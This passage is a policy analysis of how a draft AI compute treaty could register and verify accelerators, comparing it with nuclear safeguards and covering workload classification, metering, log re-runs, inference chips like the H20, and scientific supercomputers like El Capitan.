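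Classifying by purpose works even less well for supporting equipment. *Article II* defines "AI hardware" as all the hardware for training and running AI, including network equipment, power supplies and cooling. A chiller has no AI purpose until somebody installs it to cool accelerators, so an inspector could classify it only by finding out which machines it cools.

### Exemptions in nuclear safeguards

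Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem. Uranium can fuel a reactor or a bomb, but manufacturers also use it in ceramics, alloys and radiation shields. INFCIRC/153, the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1972 model for safeguards agreements, sets out when uranium should concern inspectors.

Full safeguards start when nuclear material is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. At earlier stages, a state reports only certain exports and imports of uranium and thorium, and it need not report those made specifically for non-nuclear purposes.

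A state can then ask the IAEA to exempt material. One ground is that the material serves a non-nuclear activity, even though someone could recover it. Another is that the quantity is small, whatever the use. The limits on small quantities apply to the whole country, and include one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined. Uranium enriched to at least 20 percent counts as its weight multiplied by its enrichment. For weaker material, the formula is:

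counted weight = weight × 5 × enrichment²

Under this formula, 125 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 percent, a typical level for reactor fuel, counts as one kilogram. Like adding up TPP, the method measures a ton of weak material and a small amount of strong material on the same scale. If the state wants to store or process exempt material together with safeguarded material, it must arrange for safeguards to apply to the exempt material again.

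Unlike exemption, termination ends safeguards for good. It requires that the state has consumed the material or diluted it until it has no relevant nuclear use, or that nobody could practicably recover it. For uses such as alloys and ceramics, the state and the IAEA agree on the circumstances in which safeguards may end.

A declaration of accelerators could borrow several of these ideas. The material enters the system because of what it is, and its use matters only when the state asks for an exemption. The national limit prevents thousands of small exemptions from adding up to enough material for a bomb. The rule about mixing would suit the hall with several tenants. The university's exempt GPUs would lose their exemption if they joined the same pool as the chatbot company's.

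The comparison fails because ordinary use doesn't make an accelerator harder to reuse, as putting uranium in a ceramic does. Recovering the uranium takes chemical work, but a GPU that has ranked products for five years can start training a model the same afternoon. Only destroying an accelerator could justify termination, whatever it had been used for.

Exempting accelerators by use is also harder to justify because no schedule of visits could keep up with hardware that can be converted to another use in minutes. The IAEA sets its timetable for detecting diversion with conversion time in mind, meaning the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and 3 to 12 months for natural or low-enriched uranium.

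An exemption for accelerators as strict as the one for plutonium would help almost nobody. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and the exemption of one kilogram is an eighth of that. Performing 10²⁴ operations in a year takes 32 H100s, so an equally strict limit would exempt four H100s per country.

### Recognizing a job from its signals

If a rule depends on how chips are used, someone has to check that use. Scher and Thiergart would first locate the chips, then exclude the facilities that couldn't support a large training run, and finally check what the remaining facilities are doing. For the last step, they propose "compute accounting", in which the operator logs what its chips did and the verifier confirms as much of the log as possible. The unconfirmed chip-hours must be too few to commit a violation.

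In 30 days, 10,000 H100s supply 7.2 million chip-hours, and a prohibited run needs about 281,000 of them, or 3.9 percent. Even if a verifier confirmed 95 percent of the month's work, the remaining 5 percent would be enough for a violation. Over a full year, the run would take up only 0.3 percent of the chip-hours.

Workload classification tries to supply what the log leaves out by inferring the job from power draw, network traffic or hardware counters. Training tends to produce regular swings in power because it repeats the same cycle of calculation and communication many thousands of times, while a chatbot's load varies with how much people use it through the day.

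Much of the research on classifying workloads was meant to help data centers schedule their machines. The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge of 2022, for instance, released monitoring data from more than 3,000 labelled GPU jobs for researchers to use in identifying which of 26 neural-network designs each job used. The users had no reason to hide what they were running, and all the labelled jobs were neural networks. A perfect score therefore wouldn't show that a classifier could tell a language model from a climate simulation, let alone when a government was trying to fool it.

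Scher and Thiergart assume a government that is trying to fool the verifier, and they expect that classifying jobs from measures such as power consumption will likely be difficult. They think it is more feasible if the operator gives temporary access to its code, because the verifier can then record what each declared job looks like on those machines. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could instead run the job on similar hardware under its own control, or that the operator could calculate the expected signature. They warn that a deceptive operator might finish a declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its outward appearance the same, and they call for research into how practical this is.

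False alarms are also a problem. A busy data hall may run 20,000 jobs a month, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would give inspectors 200 false alarms to investigate. Classification seems more useful for choosing where to look than for concluding that an operator has complied.

### Power and utilization

Electricity meter readings are harder to dispute, but energy doesn't convert neatly into operations. Baker and colleagues discuss an approach in which the verifier assumes that the chips ran very efficiently, so that an operator can't hide extra computation by claiming to be inefficient. This would overestimate the computation of honest operators who really are inefficient.

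If the verifier assumes 50 percent utilization for 10,000 H100s, it calculates 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations for the month. An honest operator that achieved only 40 percent can account for about 2.1 × 10²⁵, which leaves a gap of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the size of a prohibited run. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume a realistic optimum, not a theoretical one, and help the operator reach it. This might work for AI companies, which want high utilization anyway, but a climate model that spends much of its time waiting for memory may never come close to the assumed utilization.

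Accuracy also depends on where the meters are placed. A few standard meters can cover an entire building, but then the verifier has to subtract the cooling, the network and the CPU servers that handle payroll, and each subtraction adds error. Measuring every accelerator separately would avoid this but would require thousands of meters and perhaps redesigned servers. In a mixed hall, one meter per server or rack is probably a fair compromise.

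Operators will worry that the meters are being used to spy on them. Baker and colleagues suggest a solution from the IAEA, whose inspectors can read their instruments' logs on site while the owner watches. The owner could also open a random sample of the meters to check for hidden functions.

### Re-running a sample

A verifier can also ask to see the work again. The operator records its jobs in enough detail to repeat them, the verifier picks short segments at random, and a trusted computer runs those segments to see whether the results match. If a fraction f of the logged chip-hours is false, and a re-run always exposes a false entry, the chance of catching at least one in n samples is:

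1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To hide one prohibited run in a month, the operator of a hall with 10,000 H100s would have to falsify 3.9 percent of the log, and a verifier who took 75 samples would have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. Spreading the run over a year hardly helps the operator, because the false share falls to 0.3 percent but the verifier takes about 900 samples in that time, which keeps the chance of detection close to 95 percent. A hall with 2,000 H100s needs 14 samples a month, and one with 500 needs two. A run spread over several halls would be harder to catch unless the verifier sampled them as one pool.

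These numbers are encouraging, and re-running seems a better basis for confidence than classification, but it is hard to set up. The samples contain the operator's models, code and data, so they have to run on a cluster that both sides trust not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". The results must also be repeatable. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to repeating inference exactly, such as variation between hardware and software setups, and think fairly simple methods can remove all of them.

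Most of this research concerns AI jobs, but the operators with the best claim to an exemption run other kinds of work. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could develop a similar re-running method for a particular scientific program, or that the operator could do the task with a neural network, so that the verifier's existing methods apply. Weather forecasters already use neural networks for some forecasts. However, the second option could lead operators to adopt AI because of a rule meant to spare those who don't use it, which would be a strange result.

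A recommender would also be awkward to re-run. Its models may change many times a day as new clicks come in, so the operator would have to keep frequent snapshots of both the model and the data. The data would include records of what identifiable people looked at and bought.

### Guards, walls and switches

Special hardware could reduce the need to trust anyone's log. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside each accelerator, saves snapshots of its memory and compares them with the declared job, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues list similar options, including devices that record the traffic between chips, and conclude that operators could probably get around these methods until researchers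 solve several open problems.

Other checks restrict what the machines can do, so that the verifier has less to recognize. One option is to limit each group's external network connection, but even a very low cap does not stop a group large enough to complete a prohibited run alone.

Separate halls for AI and other work would help with nearly every method here. Each hall could have its own meter and network line, and an inspector who found a chatbot server in the climate hall would know something was wrong without using a classifier. But separating the halls can leave hardware idle. If a company needs 6,000 accelerators for its chatbot by day and the same number for simulations by night, it needs 6,000 in total with one shared hall and 12,000 with two separate halls.

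Separating an exempt hall also doesn't make it incapable of training. If the climate hall is full of H100s on a fast network, separation doesn't change how long it would take to convert to AI training. There is a good case for exempting a whole hall only if its machines are poor at training, and a hardware criterion would already exclude those machines.

Switching the hardware off is the easiest use to verify. A hall of switched-off servers draws almost no power, while a run on 10,000 H100s would draw 10 megawatts or more. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would need to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and that cooling equipment and waste heat provide a second check. The weakness is again conversion time, because servers that are still wired can be running again within hours or days. Seals and cameras that send an alarm would therefore have to replace occasional visits.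 Storing the network cards in another building would add days or weeks to the conversion.

The remaining source of evidence is the staff, since changing what a cluster is used for involves quite a few people. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects tend to have hundreds of employees, and that the staff who manage a cluster may know about undeclared work on it even if they don't write the code. A verifier could show these employees the relevant part of the declaration and ask whether it matches what they see. How well this works depends on how many people the operator needs to involve and how loyal they are.

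### Listing the hardware and labelling its use

Recording what an accelerator is used for works much better than making its use a condition for listing. The register would include every accelerator that meets the hardware criteria, and the operator would state what it uses each one for. How closely inspectors monitor each accelerator would depend on the stated use.

| Declared use | What the operator shows | Routine checks |
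| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched off | Power disconnected, seals intact | Meters, cameras and occasional visits |
| Non-AI work | Type of job, and code or samples where it can share them | Metering and a small number of re-runs |
| Recommender | Size of the model, form of its outputs, computation used in training | Metering and regular re-runs |
| General AI models, or no explanation | Full log of jobs | The most intensive checks available |

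If operators must declare only the accelerators they use for AI, an operator can keep one out of the inventory by lying about its use, and the verifier may never learn that it exists. If operators must declare every accelerator and label its use, the same lie only gets the accelerator a lighter inspection. The verifier still has its serial number and location, and can count it, meter it and visit the site.

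The last row of the table also gives secretive operators a choice. A government laboratory that refuses to describe its simulations could keep its code private by accepting tight network limits and constant metering. It should not receive the light treatment without describing them.

For this to work, every label needs some random checks, including those for the most innocent uses. If inspectors never visited halls labeled for climate work, a state could hide a training run in one. Each country would also need a limit on its total capacity under labels with lighter checks, like the limit on exempt uranium but far more generous. Because the hardware can change jobs within minutes, the operator would have to report a new use before it starts. The strictest checks would then apply until the verifier had confirmed the new label.

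## Do accelerators that only run inference count?

H100s that serve a chatbot belong on the register, because they could start training a model within the hour. Chips that serve a chatbot well but train slowly are harder to classify. The best-known example is Nvidia's H20, which falls outside category 3A090 but generates text about as fast as the H100.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

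A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it.

Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that prefill resembles training. The chip loads each parameter from memory and uses it for many tokens, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Decode is memory-bound, meaning that memory bandwidth limits its speed, because the chip has to read the parameters again for every new token and does very little arithmetic with them.

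Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes, and needs two operations per parameter for each token. The H100 reads its memory at about 3,350 GB/s. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 4,000 GB/s, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. At peak speed, the two chips would need these times:

| Step | H100 | H20 |
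| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic for a 1,000-token prompt | 71 milliseconds | 473 milliseconds |
| Arithmetic for one new token | 0.07 milliseconds | 0.47 milliseconds |
| Reading all the parameters once | 21 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |

An H100 that serves a single user spends over 99 percent of the decode phase waiting for memory. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP but generates each token faster.

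Operators reduce the waiting by batching, which means generating answers for many users at once so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. Beyond a certain number of users, arithmetic becomes the limit again:

break-even batch = time to read the parameters ÷ arithmetic time per token

This is about 295 users for the H100 and 37 for the H20. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, also finds that large batches make decode depend more on arithmetic. But the chip keeps a separate cache of earlier tokens for each conversation and must reread it for every new token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this step stays memory-bound at any batch size. The H20 is therefore better suited to long conversations, and the H100 to long prompts with short answers.

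### How fast is the H20?

The claim that the H20 is over 20 percent faster than the H100 at language-model inference comes from *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), written before the H20 entered mass production. The figure is close to the ratio of the two chips' memory speeds, so it is plausible for small batches.

Later measurements are less favorable to the H20. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the H800, which has the same 16-bit arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as the H100. The paper reports each chip's cost per token at rental prices of $1.85 an hour for the H20 and $5.28 for the H800. Dividing each price by the cost per token gives the chips' relative speeds. For models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the H20 generated tokens about 5 percent more slowly than the H800 and trained at about a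 ninth of the H800's speed.

TPP would predict about a seventh for both training and generation. That is roughly right for the H20's training performance but understates its generation performance by a factor of more than six.

The choice of metric greatly affects which clusters must be declared. A group of 107 H20s has a combined TPP of 253,376, just under the draft treaty's limit of 253,440 (the TPP of 16 H100s), so its owner would not have to declare it. Based on measurements by Yan and colleagues, the group could generate text about as fast as 100 H800s. If the treaty added up memory bandwidth instead, 16 H100s would be equivalent to only about 13 H20s.

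### The bandwidth limits of 2025

By early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimated that this was about 1.3 million chips. It argued that officials had written the export controls when inference played little part in developing leading models, and suggested two ways to update them. One was to control any data-center chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory if that memory would need a license when sold separately. The other was to add memory bandwidth as a criterion alongside TPP and performance density, an approach that would be easier to adjust later.

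On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The government said it was addressing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

Intel gave its Chinese clients more precise figures. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, which relays a Financial Times report, lists three limits, any one of which was enough to require a license:

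- 1,400 GB/s between the chip and its DRAM
- 1,100 GB/s of input and output
- 1,700 GB/s for the two together

The combined limit stops a designer from staying just below both of the other limits. A chip with 1,300 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,000 GB/s of input and output would be within the first two limits but exceed the combined one.

Taken literally, Nvidia's filing sets the memory bandwidth limit at the H20's 4,000 GB/s, almost three times Intel's figure. Export officials can impose a requirement by writing to individual companies, but a declaration needs one published number that every operator can apply.

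A bandwidth limit of about 1,400 GB/s would correctly leave out nearly all the servers that handle email and payroll, including those whose TPP is above 1,600. Ma and Patterson give 51 GB/s for a standard server memory module, so a CPU with 12 of them reads about 610 GB/s. But the limit would also leave out the V100, which reads about 900 GB/s, so it can't replace TPP.

The H20's legal status then changed repeatedly. About three months after imposing the license requirement, the administration said it would allow sales again (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). John Moolenaar, who heads a House committee, objected in a letter quoted by Tom's Hardware that the chip's high-bandwidth memory was "a critical factor for AI inference workloads". By October, the US had approved limited exports and Chinese regulators had banned purchases (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025, *Should the US Sell Blackwell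 Chips to China?*). In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security added memory bandwidth to its license review policy. In November, Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H20, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

The chip was just as capable throughout, so a register should list it regardless of whether anyone may currently sell it.

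### Inference inside training

Developers once used inference mainly after training had finished, but reinforcement learning has made it part of training. The model writes several answers to each problem in a batch, a checker or another model scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes a new set of answers.

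One common method compares each answer with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (answer's score − average score for the problem) ÷ standard deviation of those scores

The training program reinforces answers that have a positive advantage. If every answer to a problem gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem, although generating the answers took just as much compute.

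Generating answers takes up about half or more of the time in reinforcement learning, and the share grows with the length of the answers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured it at 49 percent of each training step for ordinary answers and 58 percent for longer chains of reasoning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found 58 to 71 percent with a 7-billion-parameter model. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 84 percent for code and 91 percent for mathematics when a model could write up to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95 percent at 32,000 tokens or more.

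Faster software only partly changes this. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) used a method that predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together. In one experiment, this cut generation from 100 to 57 seconds per step, which was still longer than the 31 seconds spent updating the parameters.

These shares measure time, including time spent waiting for the slowest answers. In one step that *EfficientRollout* timed, 99 percent of the answers were ready within 30 seconds, but the last took 123 seconds. Generation's share is smaller when measured in operations. A token takes about two operations per parameter to generate and six to train on, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total if the developer uses every answer once, and 40 percent if the developer discards half the answers. An agreement that limits training by operations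 should specify whether generation counts, because excluding it would let a developer do a third more work in the first case and two thirds more in the second.

The two jobs don't need to run on the same chips. *RollArt* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which H800s update the model and H20s generate the answers. Yan and colleagues compared three clusters that cost about the same to rent: 24 H800s with 24 H20s, 32 H800s alone, and 88 H20s alone. The mixed cluster finished 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as the others.

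The chips don't have to share a building either. *StreamRL* (2025) moved generation to 32 H20s in a separate data center and got 23 to 31 percent more work for the same hardware cost. Even with a 72-billion-parameter model, sending the updated parameters over an 80 Gbit/s link would take under 2 percent of each cycle.

A slower link would often be enough. According to *SortedRL* (2026), one round of generation with a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. At 16 bits per parameter, the model's parameters take up 64 gigabytes, which a link capped at 1 gigabyte per second can transfer in about a minute. At 10 megabytes per second, the transfer would take almost two hours.

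Models also generate training data for other models, which doesn't require a link between the sites. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which it had generated with DeepSeek-R1. An operator could generate such data at one site, store it for months and carry it to another site on a disk. To a verifier watching the first site, this would look like a busy chatbot service.

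### How many agents can work at once?

Inference capacity may also matter even if nobody uses it for training. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search or a code interpreter. The number of agents an operator can run at once depends on how many tokens its hardware can generate.

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, with a group of roughly 10,000 agents working at the same time. They took about 88 hours and used approximately 130 billion output tokens, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). If all 10,000 were active throughout, each generated about 41 tokens per second:

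130 billion ÷ (10,000 × 88 × 3,600) ≈ 41

OpenAI hasn't published how many accelerators this took. DeepSeek has reported that each H800 generating answers with DeepSeek's own model averages about 1,850 output tokens per second. At that speed, 220 H800s could have generated all of OpenAI's output tokens, but OpenAI's model is probably slower to run, and its agents also processed a lot of input. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. As an upper limit, that would rent about 32,000 H800s for 88 hours at $5.28 per chip-hour, though the customer's price presumably includes a profit.

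Even 32,000 is a small part of the world's stock of frontier accelerators. A state that stopped training new models could still run millions of agents on weapons research or cyberattacks if it had enough hardware. IFP adds that recent models improve their answers by using more computation on each task, so inference capacity affects the quality of the work as well as the amount.

This is a strong argument for counting inference hardware, but it doesn't provide an obvious threshold. OpenAI also used nearly 100 agents to settle a related problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours. If each agent generated 41 tokens per second, two or three H800s running at DeepSeek's rate could have produced their output. A threshold low enough to cover that project would also cover almost every small company with a GPU server.

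### The case for leaving inference alone

Most inference is ordinary business, such as answering customers' questions or helping programmers write code. The numerical limits in the draft treaty apply to training, so a company that only serves a permitted model has no training run to report. However, Baker and colleagues include mass deployment in their framework. They give the example of a rule that a future model must pass safety tests before large-scale release. Under that rule, a company could serve the model once it had passed.

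The framework also covers only use that lasts multiple months, so OpenAI's 88-hour project would be too short to count, however many chips it used. A rule meant to cover sudden concentrations of agents would therefore need to limit capacity at any moment as well as total use over time.

Listing inference chips would also make the register much longer. IFP cites analysts who expected inference to use 4.5 times as much computation as training by 2026, and Ma and Patterson report projections that annual sales of inference chips will grow four- to sixfold over five to eight years. A long list of chatbot servers could distract inspectors from the clusters most likely to train a prohibited model.

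But the same figures show how much hardware an exemption for inference could remove from the list. Most of it is GPUs and TPUs that can also train models. Commercial freedom is a good reason not to limit what a company does with these chips, but it is a weak reason to leave them off the list. The argument for leaving chips off is stronger when they can't train models well.

### Chips built only for inference

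Inference-only accelerators are still fairly rare in the largest data centers. Google's first TPU, from 2015, ran only inference, but the later TPUs that Google uses for its largest models also handle training. As of January 2026, Ma and Patterson knew of no GPU or TPU designed solely for language-model inference. They note that manufacturers had instead sold scaled-down training systems, with fewer chips or less memory.

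One early alternative was to fill a large chip with SRAM, a very fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits. Groq, which built its chips for inference, and Cerebras, whose machines also train models, both tried this. Language models soon became too large to fit, and both companies had to add external DRAM. Groq's first chip holds 230 megabytes, so a 70-gigabyte model needs about 300 of them. Training the same model takes about 1.1 terabytes, including the optimizer's data, or almost 4,900 chips.

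Ma and Patterson also discuss high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory used in storage drives. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for a current stack of high-bandwidth memory, at about the same reading speed. But flash wears out when a chip rewrites it too often. Inference leaves a model's parameters unchanged, while a large training run changes all of them 100,000 times or more. Unlike a software setting, this wear would be a physical obstacle to converting the accelerator to training. The accelerator would still need some DRAM, though, and could train a smaller model in that.

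Cooling limits could make decode and prefill chips differ even more. Stacking memory on the arithmetic circuits gives very high bandwidth but makes the circuits hard to cool. Ma and Patterson suggest running them slowly, which would barely slow decode because they are mostly idle then anyway. The resulting chip would be excellent at decode but have a low TPP. A chip designed for prefill would have a high TPP, and its fast arithmetic would also be useful for training. An exemption for all inference chips would therefore be too broad.

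A bandwidth test would need careful wording to include these designs. The 2025 limits refer to DRAM, so a chip that reads its parameters from flash or SRAM could score zero. It would be better to count all types of memory outside the logic die. Counting SRAM on the die as well would include ordinary CPUs, whose small internal caches are extremely fast. TPP can cover many of the SRAM chips instead. Groq advertises 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its first chip, which gives it a TPP of 6,000.

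### What the agreement limits

If an agreement limits only training, the H20 should still be on the list. With each chip training at a ninth of the H800's speed, 10,000 H20s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 11 days. IFP also found signs that Tencent used H20s for Hunyuan-Large, which took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, though Tencent's published instructions cover only fine-tuning.

Chips that can only run inference are less of a problem for a training limit. An operator could hide them and use them to generate answers for reinforcement learning, but it would still have to update the model on registered chips that can train. If each answer is used once, those updates make up three quarters of the reinforcement learning operations. It would probably be enough to declare the number of inference-only chips in each building, or even to leave them unlisted if the verifier assumes that some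 generation is hidden.

An agreement that limits deployment would have to count accelerators that only run inference, because they may be the best hardware for running agents. TPP would be the wrong measure for its thresholds. If negotiators wanted to cover any site that could generate as much text as 16 H100s, a limit of about 54,000 GB/s of total memory bandwidth would come much closer than a TPP limit. The limit would have to be higher to exempt small chatbot companies.

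If the agreement limits both training and inference, a chip should be declarable when either its TPP or its memory bandwidth is high enough, and the register should record both figures. The verifier could then calculate two totals for each site, using TPP for training capacity and memory bandwidth for generation capacity. In the mixed hall, replacing the chatbot company's H100s with the same number of H20s would reduce the training total by about 85 percent and raise the generation total by 19 percent.

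## Do scientific supercomputers count?

The climate simulation in the mixed hall needs much more precise arithmetic than a chatbot does, but many of the largest scientific machines use accelerators that are also very good at AI. A declaration therefore can't exempt these machines by their hardware alone, and someone has to ask what jobs they run.

### Why simulation needs 64 bits

Suppose a weather model stores the temperature at one point as 288 kelvin and warms it by 0.001 degrees at every step. Near 288, a standard 16-bit number can change only in jumps of 0.25, so the chip rounds each result back to 288. After 1,000 steps the air should be a degree warmer, but the model shows no change. At 32 bits the jumps are about 0.00003, which is small enough for some weather models. At 64 bits the jumps are far less than a trillionth.

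Training a neural network also adds small changes to large numbers, but only when the program updates the parameters. Developers usually keep a 32-bit copy of the parameters for that step and do the multiplications, which take most of the time, at 16 bits or fewer. Small errors in the multiplications do little harm because training is already noisy.

One GPU often does both 64-bit and 16-bit arithmetic because manufacturers sell it to both scientific and AI customers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, report that Nvidia added 64-bit support in 2008, 16-bit support in 2016 and special units for matrix multiplication in 2017. They find that 16-bit speed has doubled every 1.43 years, while 64-bit speed has taken between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double, depending on which chips they include. At those rates, 16-bit arithmetic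 gets about 130 times faster in a decade, and 64-bit arithmetic only 6 to 29 times faster.

### El Capitan in H100-equivalents

El Capitan is a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), which designs US nuclear weapons. According to Lockwood, in *El Capitan*, it entered the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers in first place in November 2024, with 44,544 of AMD's MI300A chips. Each MI300A combines a GPU with 24 CPU cores. AMD (2025) lists its 16-bit speed as 980.6 trillion operations per second without sparsity, so:

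TPP per chip = 980.6 × 16 ≈ 15,690

44,544 × 15,690 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 44,100 H100-equivalents

El Capitan's computing capacity is more than 2,700 times the draft treaty's threshold for a cluster. At 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, it could reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 6.4 hours.

The MI300A meets the other hardware criteria too. It reads its memory at 5,300 GB/s, faster than an H200, and each group of four chips has 800 Gbit/s of network capacity. AMD also advertises the chip for machine-learning training, so the "designed or marketed" wording wouldn't exclude it.

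Even for a machine this well known, the published numbers don't agree. LLNL's *Reference Systems* gives 44,544 chips, while LLNL's comparison of its machines gives 46,080. The difference is exactly three cabinets, which the laboratory may have added after the debut and which hold about 1,500 H100-equivalents. The comparison also lists a total 16-bit speed of 18,248 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), but multiplying AMD's per-chip figure by 46,080 gives about 45,200. An inventory should therefore have a date and serial numbers, and the verifier should calculate the total from the chip model's agreed score.

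### Testing the ratio of 64-bit to 8-bit speed

AI developers have little use for 64-bit arithmetic, so a chip that can do a lot of it is probably intended partly for scientists. A declaration might identify such chips by comparing their peak speeds in the two formats. The table gives these speeds for matrix multiplication, in trillions of operations per second.

| Accelerator | 64-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit ÷ 64-bit |
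| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD MI300A | 122.6 | 1,961 | 16 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 67 | 1,979 | 30 |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 5,000 | 64 |
| Nvidia B200 | 37 | 4,500 | 122 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.3 | about 5,000 | about 3,800 |

*Improved Scaling for Fast Mode of Ozaki Scheme II* (Kawakami and Takahashi, 2026) provides the figures for the GH200 and B200. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) provides those for the MI355X and B300. The second paper lists the B300's 8-bit speed as 10,000, which appears to include sparsity, so the table shows half that figure.

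The ratio does identify the B300 as an AI chip, but it isn't a safe basis for exempting the chips at the top of the table, because fast 64-bit arithmetic doesn't slow a chip's 8-bit units. A limit of 20 would exempt El Capitan, and a limit of 50 would exempt the GH200, which has the same GPU design as the H100. A state could also order an AI chip with extra 64-bit units to get under the limit. Negotiators could prevent this by capping 8-bit speed as well, but the ratio would then add very little.

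Precision is more useful for correcting TPP, which can overrate a purely scientific chip. An MI300A with only its 64-bit units, for example, would score 122.6 × 64, or about 7,850, half as much as an H100. But neural networks gain nothing from the extra digits, so the chip would train at only an eighth of the H100's 16-bit speed. Counting any format longer than 16 bits as 16 would lower its score to about 1,960, which is also an eighth of the H100's. Few chips sold today would benefit from this change, but if a country designed a science-only accelerator, TPP would no longer overrate it.

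### Emulating 64-bit arithmetic

The B300 can still be useful for science despite its low 64-bit speed, because the Ozaki scheme gets 64-bit results from low-precision units. As *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) explains, the original version replaces one matrix multiplication with several in a smaller format. The program cuts every number into slices, multiplies the slices without rounding errors and adds up the products. With eight 8-bit slices per number, this takes up to 64 matrix multiplications, although the program can skip some that don't affect the result.

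A newer version, Ozaki-II, uses remainders. To multiply 8 by 12, for example, the method would divide each number by 9, 10 and 11 and keep only the remainders. Dividing by 9 leaves 8 and 3, whose product, 24, leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 9. The same steps give 6 for 10 and 8 for 11. The only whole number below 990 (9 × 10 × 11) with those three remainders is 96, so the answer is 96. Ozaki-II scales the matrices to whole numbers and uses about 16 divisors of up to roughly 255, so each multiplication fits into 8 bits. It therefore needs about 16 matrix multiplications, one for each divisor, or 12 with a different 8-bit format.

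Świrydowicz and colleagues measured the speed of Ozaki-II on square matrices. The speeds below are in trillions of 64-bit operations per second. The GB300 system contains B300 chips.

| Matrix width | B200, native | B200, emulated | GB300, native | GB300, emulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 27 | 8 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 8,192 | 36 | 109 | 1.1 | 51 |
| 32,768 | 36 | 127 | 1.1 | 74 |

For large matrices, emulation makes the GB300 about 67 times faster, well above the B200's native speed. It also increases total memory use, from 37.5 to about 120 gigabytes for matrices 40,960 wide.

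Emulation is usually accurate. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the original scheme is typically more accurate than ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. Świrydowicz and colleagues found that Ozaki-II closely matched native results if they used enough divisors, and that it gave identical answers on three different GPUs, which native arithmetic did not. But they could make it fail by multiplying the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and dividing the matching rows of the other by the same amounts, which leaves the true product unchanged. Native arithmetic was unaffected, while the emulated results got worse as the range of magnitudes grew and were eventually badly wrong.

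Researchers disagree about how much scientific computing can do without 64-bit hardware. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) argues that, with listed exceptions, the main matrix-dominated types of simulation reduce to sequences of 8-bit multiplications and so don't require 64-bit hardware. Świrydowicz and five colleagues reply that large matrix multiplications dominate less than 10 percent of scientific computing. Of the 11 applications and benchmarks they sampled, ten mostly did other work. All six researchers work for AMD, which plans to release the MI430X, a chip with strong 64-bit hardware, in 2027. Their measurements are detailed and they published their code, but 11 programs are a small sample of scientific computing.

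A declaration doesn't need to settle this disagreement. Laboratories can buy the same accelerators as chatbot companies if Matsuoka is right. If AMD's researchers are right, many laboratories will want chips like the MI430X, which also supports modern AI. Some laboratories may also run ordinary 64-bit code on AI chips and accept that it runs more slowly. AMD's researchers estimate that on Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which can do 33 trillion native 64-bit operations per second, about 50 of the 131 pieces of code they measured would become limited by arithmetic instead of memory. Most of the rest would still be limited by memory speed, which is very high on Rubin.

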